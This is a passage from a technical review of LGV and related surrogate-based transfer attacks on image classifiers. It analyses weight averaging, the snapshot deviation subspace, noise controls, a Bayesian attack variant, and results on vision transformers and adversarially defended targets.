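The approximation leaves out terms that depend on the squares of the deviations, which do not cancel. Suppose a network has one weight, $w$, and its gradient for some colour value is $w^2-0.5$. Snapshots at $-0.1$ and $0.1$ both have a gradient of $-0.49$, close to the $-0.5$ at their average. But if the snapshots are at $-1$ and $1$, both have a gradient of $0.5$, while the average still has $-0.5$. An attacker would then raise the colour value when using either snapshot but lower it when using the averaged model.

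LGV's high learning rate makes the deviations large, so the neglected terms may matter a lot. Under the L-infinity limit, the ensemble's success rate is 10.5 percentage points higher than the averaged model's on ResNet-50 and 26.6 points higher on Inception v1. These gaps suggest that the neglected terms do matter a lot, or that the ensemble has some other advantage over the averaged model.

In this comparison, the attack on the averaged model also uses the same network for all 50 steps, whereas the LGV attack switches to a different snapshot at every step. Switching could improve transfer by itself.

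Gubri and colleagues' random-direction control roughly indicates how much switching helps. It adds new Gaussian noise to the averaged model's weights at each step, so the network keeps changing without using the snapshots' deviations. The table gives L-infinity success rates.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | Inception v1 | Average over eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged model | 84.9% | 31.5% | 50.3% |
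| Averaged model with new noise at each step | 90.2% | 34.9% | 55.8% |
| Trajectory ensemble | 95.4% | 58.1% | 70.9% |

Noise closes half the gap on ResNet-50 but only about an eighth on Inception v1. Even this gain may not come entirely from switching, because the noise also has second-order terms that the analysis neglects.

An attack that averages the gradients of all 40 snapshots at every step would be a cleaner test, because it uses the same networks throughout and its direction at any given image differs from the averaged model's only because of the neglected terms. If the improvement that the torchattacks documentation reports from using more snapshots per step extends to all 40, then switching snapshots between steps is not essential to the ensemble's advantage, and the neglected terms matter more. Using one snapshot per step would then mainly save computation by approximating the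 mean gradient over several steps.

The sign function in I-FGSM does not explain the gap between the averaged model and the ensemble either, because the L2 attack does not take signs and its gap is wider, at 25 points on average compared with 21. Taking signs can, however, change the direction of the ensemble attack. If three snapshots have a gradient of 1 for some colour value and a fourth has a gradient of −5, the mean gradient is negative, but taking one signed step with each snapshot raises the value.

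In maps of the loss around adversarial images, examples crafted on the ensemble lie in flatter regions on average than those crafted on the averaged model. Gubri and colleagues conclude that I-FGSM overfits the single set of averaged weights and ends on sharper maxima.

### Between the averaged and initial weights

The averaged weights are not always the best single surrogate. For ResNet targets, Gubri found the best surrogate between 15% and 54% of the way from the averaged model to the initial model.

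At such a point, the initial model has far more influence than it would as one more snapshot in the average. SWA does include its starting network, but with 40 snapshots that would move the average only 1/41, or 2.4%, of the way toward the initial model. The initial model would have to count as seven snapshots to move the average 15% of the way, and as 47 to move it 54%.

The noise account may explain this. The averaged weights still contain some error because the snapshots are correlated, and the initial weights contain a different error that comes from ordinary training. Mixing the two sets of weights can cancel part of both errors, just as averaging snapshots does.

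Transfer must also fall faster from the best point towards the initial model, the sharper end of the line, than towards the averaged model. The best point is 54% of the way along, slightly closer to the initial model, so if transfer fell equally quickly on both sides, the initial model would be the slightly better surrogate. But adversarial examples made with the averaged model fool every ResNet target about twice as often.

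An attacker could not choose the best point because its position depends on the hidden target. A small step from the averaged model towards the initial one might still help against ResNet targets.

### Whether averaging works like a cut in the learning rate

Lowering the learning rate also reduces noise in the weights. In the one-weight model, the variance is nearly proportional to the learning rate when steps are small, so averaging two independent snapshots reduces it as much as halving the rate does. Sandler and colleagues derived this equivalence and found that their model matched averaged training runs of a ResNet-34 on ImageNet. By the same reasoning, averaging 40 independent snapshots taken at a learning rate of 0.05 is like training at 0.00125. Averaging correlated snapshots would lower the effective rate less.

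If averaging helps transfer for this reason, cutting the learning rate should help too. It did in the CIFAR-10 experiment from *Going Further*, where transfer peaked just after each cut. When Gubri and colleagues kept the rate at 0.1 throughout, transfer plateaued without peaking. A cut at epoch 25 produced a smaller peak than later cuts because the network was still in its initial convergence.

They also checked whether the weights were bouncing across a valley before the cut. Every four training steps, they estimated whether the step had stopped short of, reached or overshot the lowest point in its direction. Steps overshot more in the five epochs before each cut than in the epochs just after it. The differences were statistically significant, although the test treats steps from a single run as independent, which they are not.

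These results suggest why LGV's averaged model transfers well. A single snapshot resembles a network on the plateau before the learning rate is cut, still bouncing across the valley. The initial model resembles a network long after the cut, when continued training at a low rate has made it sharper and less transferable. The averaged model resembles a network just after the cut, because averaging removes the bouncing without further training that could take it past peak transferability.

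The ImageNet results fit this explanation less well. Gubri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 30 and 60. Transfer to most targets again peaked soon after a cut, and they selected epoch 66 by testing each epoch on separate images and target models. The table compares the average success rates of this early-stopped network and LGV's averaged model against ten targets, calculated from the published rates for each target.

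| Perturbation limit | Fully trained network | Early-stopped network | LGV's averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 7% | 9% | 18% |
| 4/255 | 18% | 20% | 39% |
| 8/255 | 35% | 38% | 60% |

With perturbations limited to 4/255, stopping soon after a learning-rate cut raised the attack success rate by only 2 points, while LGV's averaged model raised it by 21. On ResNet-50 alone, the fully trained network reached 44.5%, the early-stopped network 51.5% and the averaged model 82.5%. If averaging did no more than an ordinary learning-rate cut, the averaged model's success rate should have been much closer to the early-stopped network's.

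The comparison is inexact because LGV's averaged model comes from a network that had finished ordinary training before the learning rate was raised again, whereas the early-stopped network had not. Averaging 40 snapshots may also remove more noise in the steepest directions than a tenfold cut in the learning rate does. A closer test would lower the rate at the end of an LGV run and compare the resulting network with the average of that run's snapshots.

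Averaging after the learning rate has fallen helps much less, as the noise account predicts. On CIFAR-10, Gubri and colleagues averaged weights from the last quarter of ordinary training, when the rate was a hundredth of its initial value. This raised average transfer success from 56.6% for the fully trained network to 60.5%, well below the peak of 67.7%. By then the weights were bouncing too little for averaging to cancel much, and they had already moved into the part of the valley where transfer is poor.

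Research on other kinds of training also suggests that averaging has some of the same effects as lowering the learning rate but can't always replace it. Averaging was a poor replacement for a falling rate in tests by Ajroldi and colleagues, but *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) reports that it kept pace with cosine decay schedules.

Hu and colleagues tested weight averaging and learning-rate decay on an image generator with 675 million weights. They measured quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images, so lower values are better. After 400,000 steps, averaging with a constant learning rate scored 9.21. Lowering the rate over the last 40,000 steps without averaging scored 9.49, and doing both scored 9.12. Averaging therefore improved quality beyond what lowering the rate achieved alone.

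Averaging weights and cutting the learning rate both reduce the noise in a snapshot taken at a high rate, so the rate-cut explanation accounts well for why LGV's averaged model transfers better than single snapshots. It explains much less of the averaged model's advantage over the initial model, which had already been through several rate cuts. Most of that advantage probably comes from where high-rate training moves the weights before averaging.

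## The subspace spanned by the snapshots

The trajectory ensemble outperforms the averaged model, which suggests that the snapshots' deviations from their average help the attack. Any variation around a good set of weights might help as much, or high-rate training might move the weights in especially useful directions. To find out, Gubri and colleagues built surrogates from random noise, random mixtures of the deviations, parts of the deviations, and another network's deviations.

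### Forty snapshots, at most 39 directions

Let $P$ be the matrix whose $K$ columns are the snapshots' deviations from the averaged weights, $w_1-\bar w,\dots,w_K-\bar w$. The deviation subspace is the set of all weights that an attacker can reach by starting from the average and adding some combination of these deviations:

$$\mathcal{S}=\{\,\bar w+Pz \;:\; z\in\mathbb{R}^K\,\}.$$

Each entry of $z$ sets how much of the corresponding deviation to add to the averaged model. Setting every entry to 0 gives the averaged model itself, and setting entry $k$ to 1 and the rest to 0 gives snapshot $k$. Subspace inference searches a set of the same form for accurate classifiers.

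The deviations sum to zero, so $K$ snapshots give at most $K-1$ independent directions. Suppose a network has only three weights, and three snapshots lie at (1, 0, 2), (3, 0, 1) and (2, 3, 0). Their average is (2, 1, 1) and their deviations are

$$(-1,-1,1),\qquad (1,-1,0),\qquad (0,2,-1).$$

The third deviation is the negative of the sum of the first two, so it adds no new direction and the subspace is a plane. Likewise, the deviations of forty ResNet-50 snapshots from their mean span at most 39 dimensions of a 25,557,032-dimensional space.

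A random direction in that space lies almost entirely outside the subspace, with only about one part in 655,000 of its squared length inside on average. Comparing the snapshots with random noise therefore involves two almost completely different sets of directions.

### Noise on gradients and noise on weights

Gubri and colleagues' simplest random controls start from the initial model. One adds Gaussian noise to the image gradient at each attack step. The other adds noise to the network's weights at each step and uses the noisy network's gradient. The table gives L-infinity success rates, with averages calculated from the rates for each target.

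| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | Average over eight targets |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 45.3% | 23.1% |
| Initial model with noise on the gradients | 46.4% | 23.5% |
| Initial model with noise on the weights | 60.6% | 31.4% |

Gradient noise made no real difference. The gain of 1.1 points on ResNet-50 is smaller than the variation between runs, and no noise level from 0.0000001 to 0.01 helped. Weight noise improved transfer to all eight targets under both perturbation limits without making the surrogate a better classifier. The ensemble of 50 noisy networks had an accuracy of 76.17%, compared with 76.14% for the initial model.

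Gubri explains the difference by approximating how weight noise changes the gradient. Let $g$ again be the image gradient and $J$ its derivatives with respect to the weights, now taken at the initial weights $w_0$. Adding noise $e$ gives

$$g(w_0+e)\approx g(w_0)+Je .$$

If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight, the change in the gradient has covariance $\sigma^2JJ^{\top}$. Noise added directly to the gradient, by contrast, is independent for every colour value. For example, changing one weight in a filter that covers two neighbouring pixels alters the gradient at both together, whereas independent noise may push them in opposite directions. Gubri and colleagues conclude that weight noise is useful because of this covariance structure.

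The stated justification for the approximation is that the best $\sigma$ was only 0.005. But the noise changes 25.6 million weights at once, so its length is about $\sigma\sqrt{25{,}557{,}032}$, or 25. The omitted terms could also contribute to the gain.

Other attackers have improved transfer by adding noise to the image, but they averaged the gradients from several noisy copies at each step. Gubri used one noisy gradient per step so that averaging would not affect the comparison.

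### Noise around the averaged model

A fair comparison with the snapshots needs noise around the same centre, the averaged model. Adding this noise raised the averaged model's success rate by 6.9 points on average over the eight targets and both limits, but the trajectory ensemble was still 16.1 points better. Its lead ranged from 4 points on ResNet-50 to 29 on Inception v1, both under the L2 limit.

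Gubri and colleagues chose the noise level that transferred best on separate images, so the amount of noise doesn't explain the gap. The best standard deviation was 0.01, which puts each noisy network at a distance of about 51 from the averaged model. Adding noise also gave slightly more variety, with 50 different networks for the 50 attack steps instead of 40.

The test therefore shows that random variation cannot replace the snapshots' deviations, but not why. Training lowers the loss as it moves the weights, so it may be able to move them farther from the average than noise can before the network stops working. In that case, the snapshots' directions would be useful because they allow large changes to the network while it still classifies well, even if they had no special connection to the target.

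### Random points inside the subspace

Gubri and colleagues next asked whether the attack needs the snapshots themselves or only the subspace they span. They drew the entries of $z$ from a Gaussian distribution, so every new network $\bar w+Pz$ mixed all the deviations in random proportions. The averages below are calculated from their results.

| Surrogate | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged model with noise in all weights | 55.9% | 62.3% |
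| Random points in the deviation subspace | 70.0% | 77.6% |
| Trajectory ensemble | 71.0% | 79.5% |

The random points nearly matched the snapshots. They did slightly better on the ResNet-50 target, at 96.0% against 95.5% under the L-infinity limit, and tied with the snapshots on the other three ResNet targets. They did worse on Inception v1, by about 4 points under either limit, and on Inception v3, by 2 points under L-infinity and almost 6 under L2.

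This result also rules out recomputed batch-normalization statistics as the reason noise does worse than the snapshots. The random points needed recomputed statistics too, and they transferred almost as well as the snapshots.

How far these points lie from the average is less clear. In the printed formula, each entry of $z$ has variance 1, so the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Pz\rVert^2=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert w_k-\bar w\rVert^2 .$$

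This is $K$ times the snapshots' mean squared distance. With 40 snapshots, a typical random point would lie $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3, times as far from the average as a typical snapshot. SWAG avoids this by dividing the matrix of deviations by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of snapshots. Gubri's thesis repeats the formula without such a factor. The instructions for Gubri and colleagues' code identify the script that draws the points but don't give the points' scale.

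The experiment probably did rescale them. The code borrows from the published implementations of SWAG and subspace inference, so it may include a factor that the formula leaves out. The success rates also make it unlikely that the sampled networks were 6.3 times as far out as the snapshots. When Gubri and colleagues added deviations to a normally trained network, doubling the deviations from their best length lowered the success rate by 33 points. The averaged model is in a flatter region, so its weights can be moved further before the success rate drops, but networks that far out would still be unlikely to match the snapshots' success rates.

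If the points have the same spread as the snapshots, then the average and covariance of the snapshots contain nearly everything that matters for attacking ResNet targets, so an attacker does not need the exact networks that training visited. Gubri and colleagues describe the subspace as "densely" related to transfer, but this can only apply to points at a suitable distance from the average, because the subspace is unbounded and weights far enough out would make a useless classifier.

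### Keeping only the main directions

Some of the 39 directions may matter more than others. Gubri and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions $u_1,u_2,\dots$ in order of how much the snapshots vary along them. They then reduced the ensemble as follows:

1. Choose a number $C$ of directions to keep.
2. Replace every snapshot with its projection onto the first $C$ directions,

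$$w_{k,C}=\bar w+\sum_{c=1}^{C}\langle w_k-\bar w,\;u_c\rangle\,u_c .$$

3. Attack the projected networks, one per step as usual.

With $C=0$, all forty networks are identical to the averaged model, and with $C=39$ they are the original snapshots. For values in between, the explained variance is the share of the snapshots' total variance along the directions kept.

Gubri and colleagues compared the results with what would be expected if each direction contributed to transfer in proportion to its variance, and if all directions contributed equally. Going from the averaged model to the full ensemble adds 10.5 points on the ResNet-50 target. If the first direction held 20% of the variance, it would add 2.1 of those points in the proportional case, but only 0.3 if all 39 directions contributed equally.

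For the ResNet-50 target, success rose almost in proportion to explained variance, and the other ResNet targets showed roughly the same pattern. For the two Inception targets, the directions contributed almost equally, regardless of how much the snapshots varied along them. DenseNet-201 and VGG19 fell in between. Gubri and colleagues conclude that a direction's importance depends on how similar the surrogate and target architectures are.

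A learning rate of 0.1 worked best against the Inception targets, and 0.05 against the ResNets. The paper's explanation is that if transfer to Inception depends less on the main directions of training, it should also be less sensitive to a learning rate that disturbs them.

The ceiling effect on ResNet-50 may explain part of the difference between architectures. The directions with the least variance are added late, when the attack has little room to improve, so they would look unimportant even if they mattered. This is less of a problem for the other ResNet targets, where the ensemble succeeds on 82% to 86% of images.

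The projection also changes both the distance and the direction of each network from the average. Removing directions brings every network closer to the average, and the mean squared distance from the average is proportional to the explained variance. Success may therefore rise with explained variance only because networks farther from the average help more. Rescaling the projected deviations to their original length would show whether the directions matter as well.

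A second-order approximation suggests why contributions might be proportional to variance. The average gradient of the snapshots is

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}g(w_k)\approx g(\bar w)+\frac12\sum_{c}\lambda_c\,g''_c ,$$

where $\lambda_c$ is the variance along direction $c$ and $g''_c$ is the second derivative of the image gradient in that direction. If these second derivatives were all about equally useful to the attack, each direction would contribute in proportion to its variance. These are the terms that the averaged model misses, so the ResNet results fit the idea that they account for much of the ensemble's advantage.

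If the low-variance directions contribute equally, they must be more useful for their size. One possible reason comes from Mandt and colleagues' model, in which every direction adds the same amount to the average loss when the gradient noise is equally strong in all directions. A small move in a steep direction can then change the network as much as a large move in a flat one. Why this would matter more for Inception targets than for ResNets remains unexplained.

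### Deviations from another run

Gubri and colleagues then tested whether the deviations are useful only around their own average. They ran LGV on a second, independently trained ResNet-50, computed its snapshots' deviations from their average $\bar w'$, and added these to the first averaged model:

$$\bar w+(w'_k-\bar w'),\qquad k=1,\dots,K.$$

Averaged over all targets and both limits, the transplanted deviations beat random noise by 8.6 points and fell 7.5 points short of the averaged model's own deviations. The table gives L-infinity success rates. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows the gain from transplanted deviations as a share of the gain from the model's own deviations, both measured against the averaged model alone.

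| Target | Random noise | Transplanted deviations | Own deviations | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.4% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 90% |
| ResNet-152 | 71.9% | 81.5% | 85.3% | 82% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 70.0% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 79% |
| WideResNet-50 | 69.2% | 78.1% | 82.1% | 81% |
| DenseNet-201 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 69.7% | 71% |
| VGG19 | 47.5% | 57.4% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Inception v1 | 34.9% | 45.4% | 58.6% | 51% |
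| Inception v3 | 13.4% | 18.7% | 25.4% | 49% |

The transplant's success is surprising because independently trained networks generally do not store the same features in the same places. A unit that responds to fur in one network may respond to wheels in the other. A deviation that adjusts related features in its own network will therefore alter a roughly arbitrary set of features after the transplant.

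Gubri proposes that the subspace consists of directions in which SGD tends to move. He cites a 2018 finding by Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer that SGD's updates are concentrated in a tiny part of the weight space. Since SGD also trained the target, the target's unknown weights should be more likely to vary along these directions than along random ones. This argument is hard to apply to a VGG19 or an Inception network, whose weights do not correspond to those of a ResNet-50.

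A simpler explanation is that the deviations have the right size in each layer. The random noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 for every weight, which is a small change to a weight of 0.1 but can cancel a weight of 0.01. Training can change some layers much more than others, and a transplanted deviation keeps these proportions even if the features no longer match. Shuffling the entries of each deviation within every layer would test this, because it preserves the overall size of each layer's change but destroys its direction. If the shuffled deviations worked as well as the unshuffled ones, layer-wise scale would explain the 8.6-point advantage over noise.

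Layer-wise scale is a poor explanation for the other 7.5 points, since both runs used the same architecture and training settings and their deviations should have similar sizes in each layer. The transplant loses the match between the deviations and the particular network, which seems to matter about as much as the general properties it preserves.

The loss was largest against unrelated architectures, where the transplanted deviations kept only about half of the gain. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that transfer to Inception targets is less sensitive to the meaningful directions around the surrogate. If that were true, using another network's directions should have made little difference there, but it lowered transfer to Inception v1 by 13 points. The principal-component results show only that the minor directions of the network's own subspace are as useful as the major ones against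 these targets, not that any directions would work.

Gubri and colleagues describe the properties that persist after a transplant as generic. The experiment supports this only for one architecture and one training setup, since both networks were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with the same settings. A ResNet-50's deviations cannot be added to a VGG19, because the two networks have different numbers of weights.

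### Halving the deviations for a normally trained model

The deviations also improve a network that has had no high-rate training, but only after shortening. For an initial model $w_0$, the surrogate consists of

$$w_0+\gamma\,(w'_k-\bar w'),\qquad k=1,\dots,K,$$

where the factor $\gamma$ sets the length of the deviations. Gubri and colleagues chose it on separate images, using ten deviations per run to save computation, and found that 0.5 was best for all eight targets. At full length, success was 32.8 points lower on average and as much as 59 points lower in the worst case.

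When the deviations were halved, success on the ResNet-50 target reached 73.3%, compared with 60.8% for the best random noise around the same kind of network. The average advantage over noise across both limits was 10 points, slightly more than around the averaged model. The directions are therefore useful even around a sharp minimum, if the moves are short enough.

Random noise needed the same adjustment. Its best standard deviation was 0.005 around the initial model and 0.01 around the averaged one. Gubri and colleagues take this agreement as further evidence that the averaged model lies in a flatter region.

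The curvature measurements predict a somewhat larger adjustment. In a quadratic bowl, the distance that causes a given rise in loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature. The initial model's trace is 8.9 times the averaged model's, which would make that distance about three times shorter. The best distance for an attack need not cause the same rise in loss around both networks, so a factor of two still agrees reasonably well with the prediction.

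A normally trained network is a weak centre for the ensemble, even with well-scaled deviations. With transplanted deviations, its average success rate under the L-infinity limit is 40.7%, while the averaged model reaches 50.3% without any deviations. Under the L2 limit, both reach about 54%.

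## Tests by other groups: a fitted Gaussian, vision transformers and defended models

All the success rates so far come from the group that invented LGV. Li and colleagues compared LGV's published implementation with six other existing attacks and their own new method, which they call a Bayesian attack. On ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50 surrogate, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 50 steps. On CIFAR-10, they used a ResNet-18 surrogate, a limit of 4/255 and 20 steps. The table gives average success rates against ten ImageNet targets and six CIFAR-10 targets, excluding the target with the surrogate's own architecture.

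| Attack | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 43.1% |
| Best of the six other existing attacks | 62.9% | 63.8% |
| LGV | 72.3% | 79.2% |
| Bayesian attack | 91.3% | 83.4% |

LGV beat the six other existing attacks on all of these targets. On seven of the ImageNet targets, LGV with a single ResNet-50 averaged a 72.2% success rate, compared with 46.6% for an ensemble of a ResNet-50, an Inception v3, a MobileNet and an MNASNet, and 57.5% for the same ensemble with Xiong and colleagues' variance reduction.

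The Bayesian attack did better still, especially on the targets where LGV had the least success. It raised the success rate from 45.8% to 73.1% on Inception v3, and from 46.5% to 77.6% on PNASNet, an architecture designed by automated search.

### Drawing networks from a fitted Gaussian

The Bayesian attack starts like LGV, with ten extra epochs at a learning rate of 0.05. Instead of storing snapshots, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights along the way, using SWAG, and draws new networks from it at every attack step. Weight $j$ of each new network follows

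$$w_j\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\bar w_j,\;s_j^2+\sigma^2\big),$$

where $\bar w_j$ is that weight's average over the run, $s_j^2$ is its rescaled variance over the run, and $\sigma=0.002$ adds a little equal noise to all the weights. The attacker only has to store an average and a variance for each weight, which for a ResNet-50 takes about 0.2 gigabytes instead of LGV's 4.

Li and colleagues left out the part of SWAG that moves all the weights together along the snapshots' deviations, because it made little difference to the success rate. Their fitted Gaussian still varies each weight by its own amount. In Gubri and colleagues' experiments, the deviations worked much better than noise of the same size in every weight. Together, these results support the idea that the deviations helped mainly by changing each weight by the right amount. But the two experiments are not directly comparable, because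 Li and colleagues' Bayesian attack also trains its network to tolerate changes in its weights.

### Training against the worst nearby weights

LGV's extra training lowers the ordinary loss. Li and colleagues want every network they might draw to have a low loss, but averaging over many draws at each training step would take too long. They lower the worst loss within a distance $\lambda$ of the current weights instead. If the loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises fastest along the gradient, so the worst displacement is

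$$\Delta^*=\lambda\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)\rVert},$$

and the training objective becomes $\mathcal{L}(w)+\lambda\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)\rVert$. The second term penalizes steep slopes. Its gradient is $H\Delta^*$, where $H$ is the Hessian, which is far too large to compute in full. They therefore estimate it by comparing gradients at two nearby points and use

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)+\frac1\gamma\Big[\nabla\mathcal{L}(w+\gamma\Delta^*)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)\Big]$$

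in place of the ordinary gradient.

On ImageNet, $\lambda$ is 1 and the second point lies $\gamma = 0.1$ away. Suppose the gradient for some weight is 1.0 at the current point and 1.2 at the second. The training step then uses $1.0+10\times0.2=3.0$, three times the ordinary gradient. The added term is therefore largest where the slope steepens quickly. SAM is closely related but uses only the gradient at the second point.

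Each training step needs two gradients, so ten epochs take about 25.6 million forward and backward passes on ImageNet, twice as many as LGV.

On CIFAR-10, the worst of 100 networks with random noise in their weights classified 90.59% of test images correctly before the extra training, compared with 91.68% for the network without noise. After the training, the network without noise reached 92.65%, and the worst noisy network reached 91.91%, which is higher than the accuracy of the network without noise before the training.

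### How much comes from training and how much from sampling

The Bayesian attack differs from LGV in both its training objective and the way it obtains new networks. Li and colleagues tested simpler versions that help separate the effects of these two differences. In the table, "equal noise" means noise of the same size for every weight. The ImageNet column is calculated from the rates for VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception v3, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet v2.

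| Surrogate | Learning rate of extra training | ImageNet, five targets | CIFAR-10, six targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 31.5% | 43.1% |
| Equal noise | – | 56.3% | 57.4% |
| Equal noise, worst-case training | 0.001 | 82.9% | 79.0% |
| Fitted Gaussian, worst-case training | 0.05 | 92.7% | 83.4% |
| LGV | 0.05 | 78.1% | 79.2% |

In the third row, worst-case training with a learning rate of only 0.001 beat LGV on ImageNet and matched it on CIFAR-10. In Gubri's comparison, snapshots collected at a low rate with the ordinary objective were no better than random noise. A high learning rate is therefore not the only way to turn a finished classifier into a good surrogate.

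The extra epochs alone could explain some of this gain, but another experiment suggests that the worst-case term matters. Li and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 on ImageNet. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 removes the term and leaves something close to LGV with a fitted Gaussian in place of the snapshots. Success rose as they increased $\lambda$ from 0, then dropped sharply when $\lambda$ became too large.

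The method in the fourth row of the table raises the learning rate, moves the centre to the averaged weights and fits a separate variance to each weight, so any of these changes could explain the further gain of 10 points on ImageNet.

Li and colleagues also credit the unlimited supply of networks, because they believe more surrogates improve transfer. But an attack that draws one network per step uses only 50 networks in 50 steps, ten more than LGV. Gubri and colleagues also tried sampling random points in the subspace spanned by LGV's snapshots, and these did slightly worse than the snapshots. Unlimited sampling therefore probably explains little of the 19-point lead on ImageNet, and the training objective probably explains much more. Li and colleagues do not list how many networks they draw per step, so some of the lead may also come from extra computation.

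The lead may also be smaller at LGV's usual perturbation limit. To compare their method with cSGLD, Li and colleagues ran it at that limit, 4/255, with the same steps that Gubri and colleagues used for LGV. It fooled a ResNet-50 on 97.1% of images and a ResNeXt-50 on 77.9%. In Gubri and colleagues' experiments, LGV reached 95.4% and 83.7% against the same architectures. These results, like the much smaller lead on CIFAR-10, suggest that the 19-point lead depends on the test conditions. They don't show that LGV is better on ResNeXt-50, because the two groups used different images and starting networks.

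Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) extended the method in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* by adding random noise to the image as well. On ImageNet, without extra training, adding noise to both the weights and the image raised average success by 17 points over adding it to the weights alone. LGV also benefits from input diversity, so varying the image seems to help even when the weights already vary. With extra training, Li, Guo and colleagues report a 19% improvement on ImageNet over their earlier method, which must come from a harder test because the earlier method had already reached 91.3%.

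### Vision transformers

All the targets so far are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into patches and learns which ones to combine. Li and colleagues tested their ImageNet attacks, still crafted on a ResNet-50 at 8/255, on four vision transformers. ILA++, the best of the other existing attacks on ImageNet, takes a perturbation from a first attack and strengthens its effect on a middle layer of the surrogate.

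| Target | I-FGSM | ILA++ | LGV | Bayesian attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 4.7% | 9.5% | 11.2% | 21.7% |
| DeiT-B | 5.9% | 21.3% | 20.0% | 43.5% |
| Swin-B | 5.2% | 14.9% | 12.1% | 21.8% |
| BEiT | 3.6% | 11.8% | 11.7% | 29.8% |

LGV more than doubled the success rate of I-FGSM on every transformer, but it failed on at least 80% of images. On the ten convolutional targets, its success rates ranged from 46% to 89%. This fits the pattern in Gubri and colleagues' results, where LGV did best on other ResNets and worst on Inception v3.

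LGV also lost its lead over ILA++, which did slightly better on three of the four transformers. The Bayesian attack averaged 29.2%, compared with 13.8% for LGV, so an attack that uses variation around a single ResNet-50 can transfer to transformers much better than one that uses LGV's snapshots.

### Adversarially trained targets

Adversarial training is a common defence that trains a network to classify adversarial images correctly. Li and colleagues tested four networks trained this way, again at 8/255.

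| Defended target | I-FGSM | ILA++ | LGV | Bayesian attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9.3% | 10.1% | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| DeiT-S | 10.7% | 11.1% | 11.5% | 12.0% |
| Inception v3 | 11.9% | 15.5% | 18.0% | 25.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 9.5% | 30.9% | 39.1% | 67.1% |

On the defended ResNet-50, LGV gained only 1.3 points over I-FGSM, even though the target has the same architecture as the surrogate. The results for EfficientNet-B0 were very different, so the term "adversarially trained" covers defences of widely varying strength.

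They also attacked a ResNet-50 protected by randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common prediction. With perturbations limited to 16/255, I-FGSM succeeded on 9.7% of images, LGV on 17.6% and the Bayesian attack on 29.3%.

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested LGV and other attacks against a wider range of defences. Their test is not fully independent, because Cordy also co-wrote the LGV paper. The surrogate was a WideResNet-50, and the perturbation limit was 4/255. For LGV, they trained the surrogate for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 and saved eight snapshots per epoch. They ran ten attack steps, so they used only ten of the 40 snapshots on each image.

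LGV fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 90.1% of images. TREMBA, which combines a surrogate with queries to the target, reached 89.6% but needed about 4,000 model evaluations per image, compared with ten for LGV. LGV probably did best of the attacks that make no queries. This is uncertain only because one table gives a success rate of 77.9% for Admix, which mixes other pictures into the image, and another gives 99.95%. The lower figure is more plausible, because Admix reached only 93.0% at the larger perturbation limit of 8/255.

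LGV almost always failed against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The paper's tables are inconsistent here too, giving its success rate as 1.3% in some places and 2.9% in others. On four larger networks with stronger defences, LGV succeeded on about 1% of images. Raising the limit to 16/255 increased its success rate on the defended ResNet-50 only to about 15%, compared with 99.7% on the ordinary one.

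The paper highlights a fall from 87.4% to 2.2% for LGV. This doesn't exaggerate the effect, but it is a poor comparison because the first target is an ordinary ResNet-50 and the second is an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The results for two ResNet-50s support the same conclusion without changing the architecture.

AutoAttack, a standard test with full access to the target, fooled the defended ResNet-50 on 43.8% of images at 4/255. Square, which queries the target and uses no surrogate, fooled it on 16.1%. Adversarial images therefore exist for many of the pictures on which LGV fails, but the ordinary surrogate's gradients do not lead to them.

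### Starting from a defended surrogate

An attacker who expects a defended target could start from a defended surrogate. Djilani and colleagues tried this with two WideResNet-101s, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. The table gives success rates at 4/255.

| Attack | Surrogate | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Defended ResNet-18 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Ordinary | 51.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
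| Momentum | Defended | 16.0% | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Ghost networks | Ordinary | 49.4% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Ghost networks | Defended | 18.0% | 14.2% | 8.2% |
| LGV | Ordinary | 87.4% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| LGV | Defended | 81.3% | 2.8% | 1.6% |

With momentum and ghost networks, a defended surrogate worked much better than an ordinary one against defended targets, but much worse against the ordinary target. The gradients of defended networks were also closer in direction to each other than to those of ordinary networks, which helps explain the result. Djilani and colleagues note that Zheng and colleagues, who tested 59 attacks in their benchmark BlackboxBench, found the same benefit from matching the surrogate's training to the target's.

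Changing the surrogate hardly affected LGV because LGV's few extra epochs of training at a high learning rate had removed the defence. The defended surrogate had become much like an ordinary one, and attacks made on it transferred similarly. Djilani and colleagues tested ten snapshots from the defended network with AutoAttack, and none classified any attacked image correctly. Ten ghost networks made from the same surrogate still classified 51.5% of attacked images correctly on average.

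This makes LGV convenient against ordinary targets, since even a defended starting network gives a good surrogate. But it also removes the robustness that an attacker wants in a surrogate for defended targets. Continuing adversarial training while collecting the snapshots might preserve that robustness, although it would take more computation.

### Comparisons with attacks from 2025

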